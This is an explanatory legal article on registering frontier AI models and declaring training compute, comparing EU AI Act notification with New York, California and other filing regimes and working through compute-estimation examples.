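# The legal effect of registering frontier AI models and declaring their training compute

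## What developers must file, and the questions a filing raises

Several governments now require the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models to file information with a public authority. In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission when one of its models passes a certain size. California requires reports of serious safety incidents, and from 1 January 2027 New York will require a statement about the company that names its owners and contact persons. People tend to call all of these filings registration, which is a little misleading because their legal effects differ. A filing may be a condition of operating lawfully, or it may only report something that was already true.

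The legal effect of a filing is the change it makes to the developer's duties, the regulator's powers, and perhaps the legal position of customers and investors who never saw the document. Most of the AI rules are new and courts have rarely interpreted them, so lawyers have to rely on older registers of companies, land, chemicals or vehicles for concepts that the AI statutes leave undefined.

### Frontier models and training compute

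An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts while working through data until the model performs well. A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Policy papers have tried to define the term more precisely in different ways. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it by danger, as a highly capable model that could have abilities severe enough to threaten public safety, such as designing new biochemical weapons or evading human control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it by relative performance, and includes any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks.

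Legislators mostly define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is a crude measure. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. California uses the same figure. A mediocre model can therefore legally count as frontier, while a model trained with less computation falls outside the definition even if it is alarmingly good at a single dangerous task.

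The figure refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are easily confused with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at its rated speed for a week. At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would take a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" and imposes extra safety duties. Reaching the American threshold in the same time would take ten times as many chips.

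Regulators worry about what a model can do, but they count training operations mostly because they can get that figure early. They can't test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before it is on the market. Heim and Koessler point out that training compute follows from the plan for the training run, so a developer can estimate it before the run starts. The legal texts make use of this. Under the EU rule on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify from the day the model meets the condition or from the day "it becomes known that it will be met". New York's definition of a frontier developer, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes it, includes a company that has only begun a training run and intends to use the threshold amount of compute. The former US federal rule, an executive order that President Biden issued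 in October 2023, required notice before development, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, correlates with capability through the regularities that researchers call scaling laws, and rises with the cost of training, so small firms mostly stay out of scope. Their support for compute thresholds is fairly restrained. They argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to show regulators which models to examine, and should not by itself settle which safety measures a developer has to take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says more bluntly that capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for risk, and that compute is one step further removed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats any threshold as a compromise between what regulators would like to know and what can be measured.

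Filings have two limits. First, the regulator has only the developer's own compute figure for now. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, could verify such a figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no jurisdiction it examined had set up an independent technical means of doing so. Second, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference, the computing used to run a finished model, although heavy use of it can lift a model below the threshold to frontier performance.

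### Four things that people call registration

Notifying a regulator means telling it that something has happened or is about to happen. The regulator may add the notice to a public list or keep it on file without publishing it.

Registering a company puts an identifiable legal person on record. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) stress in *AI Model Registries* that a corporation has to name an agent who accepts legal papers on its behalf, so that people who want to sue it know where to go. Registering a product creates a record of the product itself. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, a supplier registers each substance it makes or imports above one tonne a year, together with safety data. American makers of medical devices do both, registering their establishments with the Food and Drug Administration and listing their individual devices.

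A licence differs from all of these because an authority decides whether the applicant may act at all. McKernon and colleagues describe licensing as a system in which the authority decides before a product reaches the market and can later withdraw it. Doctors, hospitals and drug factories all need licences.

The AI regimes do not fit neatly into these categories. The EU filing is a notification about a model, but because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, the result resembles a product register. New York's rule is much closer to a company register. As reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, it requires names, addresses, significant owners and three contact persons, and the state will publish a list of developers. The statute's term for the filing is "disclosure statement", and "registration" appears in Section 1428 only once, in the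 clause about owners of publicly traded companies, although the state and the press now speak almost exclusively of registering. Neither Article 52 nor Section 1428 requires a licence, so a developer does not have to persuade anyone that its model is safe before training or releasing it.

### What a filing can do to a legal status

Sorting filings by their subject, company or model, still leaves open what they change. For that, lawyers use a different set of distinctions.

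A declaratory filing reports a legal status that exists whether or not anyone files. For example, a child has parents, and usually a nationality, from birth, and registering the birth mainly makes these facts easier to prove.

A constitutive act is a filing or official decision that itself creates a legal status. A company, for example, does not exist until the registrar incorporates it, even if its founders have long been trading under its name. A founder who signs a contract for the company before then may well be personally bound.

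A filing is a condition of operation if an activity is unlawful without it, even though the regulator approves nothing. Vehicle registration is close to this. A person can own an unregistered car and keep it in a garage, but it is an offence to drive it on a public road.

One statute can combine several of these mechanisms. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission, and it also lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model. If a provider fails to notify, the extra duties may apply to it already or only once the Commission designates the model, depending on which of the two steps, if either, is constitutive.

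A person has actual notice of a fact when they know it. Constructive notice is knowledge that the law attributes to a person because a record exists, whether or not they read it. For instance, a buyer of land usually takes it subject to a mortgage that appears in the land register. Inquiry notice is knowledge that the law attributes to a person who had reason to investigate and did not, such as a buyer who sees strangers living in the house and does not ask why they are there.

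The European and New York lists will be open to anyone, so a business customer could easily look up its supplier. Public access alone does not mean the law will treat a customer as having done so, and neither Article 52 nor Section 1428 contains a rule on this.

### Early proposals for a national registry

The idea of a register for large models is older than any of the current filings except China's. In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about these models. It proposed that each country set up a registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, near or slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would have to confidentially report their models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to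 the registry. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

Hadfield and colleagues expected the registry to show officials who was building what, help them enforce existing laws, such as export controls and bans on biological weapons, and build their expertise for later rules. They also expected most developers who complied to be harmless, and thought anyone who evaded such a light duty would merit a closer look. They distinguished their plan from the EU's draft AI Act, which provided for a public database and imposed substantive requirements on the models in it.

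Registration was proposed as a simple first step that might one day support licensing, but it would already give a regulator much of the power to withdraw a licence. A ban on using unregistered models makes filing a condition of operation, and the proposed penalties for inadequate or deceptive disclosure included removal from the register. A regulator could therefore take a model off the market by removing its entry. Registration would still differ from licensing at the point of entry, because the registry would judge the disclosure, not the model's safety.

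That same summer, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) recommended that the US government set thresholds for frontier models and track the data centres capable of producing them, with identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute. A register that relies on developers to come forward could miss those that do not, and officials could compare it with records held by data centres.

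In 2024, McKernon and colleagues, again including Hadfield, proposed a detailed design for the registry. Developers would register models before deployment and confirm or update their entries twice a year. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover, and business customers would have to verify that a model was registered. McKernon and colleagues ruled out licensing and mandatory safety standards for the time being because they considered safety testing too immature to support them.

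Legislators adopted parts of this. New York's ban on operating without a current disclosure statement resembles the 2023 plan, but the sentence containing the ban names only large frontier developers, and the statement covers owners in much more detail than training data. The EU kept its substantive duties and adopted a published list.

### The regimes and the open questions

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York, the newest case, opened its filing portal on 10 November 2026, run by DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and resembles California's SB 53 but adds independent audits. China's algorithm registry, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, covers algorithms that generate content or that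 could sway public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of compute.

| Regime | Who files | What triggers the filing | With whom | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Since August 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer: a model above 10^26 operations and group revenue above $500 million | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | DIGIT | From 1 January 2027 |
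| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Critical safety incidents; for large developers, also periodic risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety incidents, on lines similar to California's | State authorities | From the start of 2027 |
| China, algorithm registry | Providers of content-generating or opinion-shaping algorithms | Making the service public; the provider has ten days | Cyberspace Administration of China | Since March 2022 |
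| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of very large AI systems | Training compute above a level fixed by decree | Ministry of Science and ICT | Since January 2026 |
| United States, Executive Order 14110 | Companies developing very large models | Training above 10^26 operations | Department of Commerce | October 2023 to January 2025 |

Each row raises much the same questions for a lawyer advising the developer or one of its customers. Does the filing create duties, or did the developer already owe them? Is it complete when the developer sends it, when it reaches the portal, or only when an official accepts it? Who, besides the regulator, is treated in law as knowing its contents? What does it prove if the developer calculated the compute figure itself? If nobody files, what happens to the model, the company, and other people's contracts that depend on them?

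## The compute declaration: what is counted and what the number triggers

An EU notification consists largely of the provider's estimate of training compute and a description of how it made that estimate. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider gives the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25), and describes any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

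The Commission expects less precision than two significant figures imply. A provider may use any estimation method if, in its own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that declares 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore estimates that the true figure is between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25. This margin matters mainly near the threshold, where a provider could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 but have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission expects a provider that starts out below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute and to notify if the total reaches the threshold, but the guidelines have no separate rule for an estimate whose margin of error includes the threshold.

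### Estimating training compute

The hardware-based method starts from the machines and multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve. Chips often wait for data or for each other, so U is well below one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, put U at 20% to 60% for language models. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their views are not the Commission's. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator was trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

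The architecture-based method counts the arithmetic that the model itself requires. For large language models of the dense type, in which every parameter takes part in every step, the Commission gives an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their training text. Erben and colleagues explain that, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters, or six in total.

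The two methods often give different results. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, which is more than the Commission's 30% margin. One method could put a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 1.1 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues suggested that providers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together). The Commission instead lets the provider choose the method, which is simpler but gives a provider near the threshold some room to pick the more convenient figure. The provider must document its assumptions and uncertainties.

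### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The developer could check it against its hardware records. If it used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and achieved 40% of that peak, the run would have taken about 65 days:

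16,384 × (5.6 × 10^6 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The invented model is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues calculate that training Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a more detailed one that accounts for the length of the training texts. The difference is about 6%, so the simple formula seems good enough for a dense model.

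The estimate can be far off for other designs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. If our 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

### Which operations count

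The AI Act bases its threshold on the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes computation used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Pre-training is the long first run on a large body of data, and fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more selective set. Synthetic data is training material produced by the same model or another one.

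The European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and in any case all compute that directly updates its parameters. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. If it builds existing weights (the trained parameters of a model) into a new model, it adds the compute used to produce those weights.

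The exclusions are also quite generous. A developer does not count safety testing, failed experiments, or research that only added to its staff's knowledge. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger "parent", the developer leaves out the parent's training compute. This exclusion could matter a great deal, because a developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and pass on much of its ability to a smaller model whose own count stays below 10^25.

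Erben and colleagues would count some compute differently from the Commission. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, since the combination mostly reuses existing abilities. Under the Commission's approach, the developer adds up all ten and reaches 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also proposed letting developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, an exemption the guidelines don't include.

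The recital also refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats everything the provider later does to a model, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and wants the provider to monitor compute throughout. On the Commission's reading, a provider that released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and kept training it would have to notify once the total passed 10^25 FLOP. The provider could cite the recital in its defence, though a recital cannot override the articles of an EU law.

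The definition of a frontier model in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as worded in Assembly bill A. 9449, counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

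| Type of computing | EU, as the Commission reads the AI Act | New York, on the wording of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later training that updates parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | No express rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | No express rule |
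| Training the parent model in distillation | Does not count | No express rule |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Does not count | No express rule |
| Safety evaluations and failed experiments | Does not count | No express rule |

### Adding reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If our developer uses another 7 × 10^25 FLOP for this, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which exceeds New York's threshold.

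New York's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so the developer can't argue that only pre-training counts, and that argument would be weak in California too. But the developer could argue that computing "for" reinforcement learning covers only updating the parameters, not producing the answers the model trains on. By the rule of thumb above, producing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the developer trains once on everything the model produces, a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 FLOP went into producing answers and three quarters into updates. Adding only the updates, 5.25 × 10^25 FLOP, to the other 3.6 × 10^25 gives about 8.9 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. If the developer discarded most of the answers before training, updates would make up a smaller share of the 7 × 10^25 and the total would be lower still.

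The argument looks weak to me in one respect, but

 no court has yet had to reject it: reinforcement learning cannot take place unless the model produces answers, so the ordinary meaning of the words covers both parts. Erben and colleagues illustrate how much can depend on this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move through search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the work. They would include the search, because the games were useful only to the model that was playing them.

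The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule and its treatment of discarded samples suggest that compute used for reinforcement learning counts. Whether it counts makes no difference for this model in the EU, because pre-training alone took the model past the threshold.

The developer would report the new total to the Commission as 1.1 × 10^26, and with a 30% margin of error the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. New York's definition has no margin of error. A developer this close to the American threshold cannot be sure from its own estimate whether it is over, and the cautious course is to assume that it is.

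### What the number triggers

In the EU, a figure above 10^25 FLOP triggers the duty to notify and a rebuttable presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The presumption lets the law infer these capabilities, which are hard to prove, from the amount of compute, which is easy to prove. Anyone who disagrees must show otherwise. A model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider owes the extra safety duties.

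The provider has the burden of disproving the presumption and can try to do so when it notifies the Commission. The Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if the model has high-impact capabilities, but it must then demonstrate those capabilities without relying on the presumption.

To rebut the presumption, a provider has to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission expects the bar for such capabilities to rise as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays the same until amended. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that was among the best in 2023 might be far behind the best models today, so its provider would have a much better argument now, although the presumption would still apply. When assessing such arguments, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold as well as its test results.

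The Commission uses a looser test than a presumption to decide whether something is a general-purpose AI model. It looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft set a lower figure, 10^22, and treated it as a presumption, while the final version has only an "indicative criterion". A system that only transcribes speech is outside the class even at 10^24 FLOP.

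In New York and California, the compute threshold is part of a legal definition, so a developer has no presumption to rebut. It may dispute the arithmetic or argue that its model is too narrow to be a foundation model, but proving that the model is mediocre or harmless does not help. This makes the American rule more predictable than the EU's but less flexible, though its threshold is ten times higher and covers far fewer developers.

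### Companies that modify another company's model

Many companies further train a model that someone else has trained. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, so the European Commission has set another indicative criterion. The company becomes the provider if its further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company that modified it must notify. Orrick points out that the rule covers only other companies. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result is still the same model.

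For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. But developers often keep their figures secret, and a modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute has to use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24. It would therefore become a provider at little more than a quarter of the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so modifiers of large models have a good reason to ask for the original compute figure in their contracts.

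The one-third rule can also leave a gap. Suppose a company modifies a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, using another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. But the company used less than a third of the original compute, so by the Commission's criterion it is not a provider, and the original developer never trained a model above the threshold. It seems that neither would have to notify, although the Commission could still assess the case individually. The Commission thinks few modifications currently use a third of the original compute, and describes the rule as mainly one for the future.

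New York's wording creates a similar problem when two companies train one model. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. Suppose one company does our pre-training, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second, unrelated company does the reinforcement learning, at 7 × 10^25. The finished model has passed the 10^26 threshold, but neither company alone has used that much. Read literally, the statute would cover a frontier model that has no frontier developer. New York's attorney general could argue that the definition of the model includes "the original training run", so the first company's compute should count toward the second company's total. The words "the person has used" make that argument difficult, and no court has decided the point. In the EU, the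 second company would clearly be a provider, since it used almost twice the original compute.

### The dispute over compute as a measure

One objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of what models can do, which is what regulators care about. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warns in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* that such thresholds may not reliably capture the level of risk and could lock in particular technologies and business models. It also sees them as a departure from the Act's original design, which was technologically neutral and considered the context in which people use a system.

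The technical evidence partly supports this. Erben and colleagues find that pre-training compute predicts a model's next-token accuracy very well but doesn't reliably predict its performance on any particular task. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% using about 2% more compute. Specialised results like that don't necessarily carry over to general ability, and they think small models still lack the flexibility of large ones. They are more concerned that developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with little compute. In that case, they say, thresholds would no longer work as a preventive tool.

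A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways that call for opposite changes, so no single number can solve both problems. Developers learn to get the same ability out of less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing. They grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, or about tenfold every year and a half. A threshold set at the frontier therefore soon covers models well behind it, which is a reason to raise it.

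The main reply, which Heim and Koessler make, is that a provider knows its compute in advance. Recital 112 of the AI Act relies on the same point. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the best approach for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

This is a good reason for regulators to use compute, but it doesn't justify 10^25 in particular, because a provider would also know in advance whether it was going to cross 10^26. The argument also becomes weaker as developers shift effort from one large, planned run to later rounds of reinforcement learning, which they can extend if the results are promising. The developer in our example might not have known during pre-training that it would end up above 10^26.

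Erben and colleagues accept compute as a first filter and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They think the filter works best when it is used to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models and the figure is reviewed twice a year. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep up with the frontier, but developers could not plan around it, and the leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it.

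### How many models exceed the threshold

Nobody seems to have a firm count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Most developers don't publish their compute, so outsiders estimate it from chips, parameters and test results. The usual source is Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, but the figures attributed to it disagree. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a compliance news site, reported that Epoch's data for April 2026 showed 12 notable models above that level. A month later, the site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a second-hand count of more than 30 and labelled its sourcing weak. The number of such models is unlikely to have more than doubled in a few weeks, so the two counts probably used different criteria or one of them is wrong.

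Forecasts have been even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative number of models for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited an Epoch count of at least 201 models, with another 126 that might qualify. So the systemic-risk class probably has dozens of models, already more than the ten or twenty that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

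### Whether the Commission has moved

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

The Commission has been under pressure to update the compute threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary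 legislation* (2026), drawing on an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although he expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned. No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold by early October, so the presumption still begins at 10^25 FLOP.

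If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to our model after pre-training, but it would apply again after reinforcement learning. The definition of high-impact capabilities would stay the same. The provider of a model between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to rebut the presumption, but the model would still belong to the systemic-risk class if it matched the most advanced models.

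## Filing that reports an existing status: the EU notification

A provider must notify the European Commission when its model passes 10^25 FLOP. On the Commission's reading, the extra safety duties start when the model meets the legal condition for systemic risk, whether or not the provider has filed. The notification is therefore declaratory. A provider that files late doesn't postpone its duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, and it also breaks the duty to notify.

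This is the Commission's interpretation, and it does not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and no case on it has reached the Court yet.

### How Articles 51 and 52 fit together

Article 51 of the AI Act defines the systemic-risk class, and Article 52 sets out the procedure. A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(1)(a)), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Article 51(1)(b)). Membership does not depend on notification in either case. Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify when its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so the filing reports a status the model already has or is about to acquire.

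The European Commission concludes in its guidelines that a model joins the class as soon as it meets either condition, and that its provider must comply from then on.

Some of the wording of Article 52 suggests that the Commission's decision creates the systemic-risk status. If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the model "shall be considered" a model with systemic risk, and the Commission may "designate" a model that nobody has notified it of. A provider could argue that there would be nothing to decide if the model already had the status. The argument has some force for designation, because Article 52(4) uses the same verb for a decision that clearly does create the status. But it would mean that a provider that concealed its model owed nothing until the Commission found out, while one that notified on time and raised no objection owed the duties at once. A court would probably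 want to avoid such an odd result.

The Commission's reading also creates a difficulty for models that have high-impact capabilities without reaching 10^25 FLOP, such as one distilled from a much larger parent. Such a model would join the class automatically, but the guidelines tie the duty to notify to the facts that trigger the presumption, currently the compute threshold and the one-third rule for modified models. The provider would then owe the safety duties without having to notify anyone and without anyone having told it that those duties applied.

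Read literally, Article 52(1) is broader and requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. The Commission's web pages tend to support this reading. The short summary above the Commission's text of Article 52 mentions the compute threshold "or high-impact capabilities", although such summaries have no legal force. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells providers to notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A provider with a small but very capable model would be unwise to rely on the narrower guidelines.

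### The two-week limit and notice before training

The provider must notify "without delay", and within two weeks at most. The two weeks can start before the model meets the requirement, if it is already known that it will. Since developers allocate computing power in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then.

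The model in the previous section needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and about 65 days of pre-training. If the developer settles its plan 30 days before the run, it must notify the Commission at least 16 days before the run begins. If the chips work at a steady rate, the total passes 10^25 FLOP about 18 days into the run, so the notification is due roughly a month before the presumption applies. The provider is then reporting a forecast. If it later cancels the run, it has notified the Commission of a status that never arises, and nothing in Article 52 suggests that the filing alone would create the safety duties.

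The guidelines also seem to require slightly more foresight than the Act does. Article 52(1) refers to what "becomes known", while the Commission wants notice if the provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the requirement. A developer that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP but keeps chips in reserve to extend the run doesn't know that it will pass the threshold, though it may well foresee it. The Act's wording would let this developer wait, but under the Commission's reading its notice might already be late.

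It is also a little unclear when the duties start. Under the Commission's general rule, the duties in our example would begin about 18 days into the run. But the Commission also wants providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin at the start of pre-training and which therefore includes those first 18 days. A developer that has already told the Commission what it is building would be sensible to start its risk assessment on the first day of the run.

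### Four paths after the threshold

The guidelines give a starting date for each course the procedure can take. The last row of the table shows the other kind of designation for comparison.

| What happens | When the duties begin | When they end |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies and does not dispute the status | When the model meets the condition | Article 52 has no procedure for this |
| The provider notifies with arguments, and the Commission rejects them | When the model meets the condition | Article 52 has no procedure for this |
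| The provider notifies with arguments, and the Commission accepts them | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| The provider does not notify, and the Commission designates the model under Article 52(1) | When the model met the condition, before the designation | Article 52 has no procedure for this |
| The Commission designates the model under Article 52(4) | When the Commission informs the provider | If a reassessment finds no systemic risk |

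If the provider does not dispute the status, the Commission has nothing to decide. That is simple for both sides, but it can leave the provider without a procedure for ending the status later. Under Article 52(2) a provider presents its arguments "with its notification", and the right to ask for a reassessment under Article 52(5) covers only models designated under Article 52(4). A provider might notify without argument because its model is one of the best, then find three years later that the model is well behind. It could argue that the status has lapsed by itself, since the Commission accepts that the bar for high-impact capabilities rises. That argument is consistent with a status that depends on facts and not on filings, but relying on it would be risky because the model would still be above 10^25 FLOP and the presumption would still apply.

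If the provider presents arguments, the Commission must assess them and give reasons for its decision. Before rejecting them, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. The provider must produce evidence, such as benchmark results, that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model which needs mitigation still poses the risk. The duties continue in the meantime, so a provider that waits for the decision before evaluating its model will, if it loses, have been in breach since the model met the condition.

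An acceptance ends the duties from the moment the provider learns of it, though not necessarily for good. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it emerges that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and under the guidelines the model then "becomes" a model with systemic risk. The word suggests that the duties restart with the reversal, though the passage gives no date. That would be reasonable where the facts have changed, but lenient towards a provider that obtained its exemption with false information.

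Timing is worst for a provider that never notifies, because on the Commission's reading its duties apply from the day the model passes the threshold. If a model passes the threshold on 1 March, and the Commission discovers this in October and designates the model on 1 November, the provider has on that reading missed eight months of risk assessment. It may also be fined for failing to notify. For timing purposes, the Commission treats designation under Article 52(1) as confirming a status the model already had, although designation looks like a constitutive act.

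### Designation that creates the status

Under Article 52(4), by contrast, the Commission's decision creates the status. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. If it had designated the same model this way on 1 November, the provider's extra duties would have started on the day the Commission informed it and would not have covered the previous eight months.

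This timing is fair to providers because, although they can calculate their own training compute, they can hardly be expected to predict how the Commission will weigh the criteria listed in Annex XIII.

*ESM3*, a model for protein biology, is a possible candidate for designation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission first read "generality" broadly enough to count ESM3 as a general-purpose model, and then designate it as having systemic risk. The first step is necessary because the guidelines' criteria for a general-purpose model include generating language, images or video. If the Commission followed the proposal, the provider's systemic-risk duties would start when the provider was told of the decision, however long the model had been available. The paper also suggests dropping or loosening the language criterion, which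 the Commission can do alone because the guidelines are not binding. For the same reason, the Commission could revise its reading of when duties begin.

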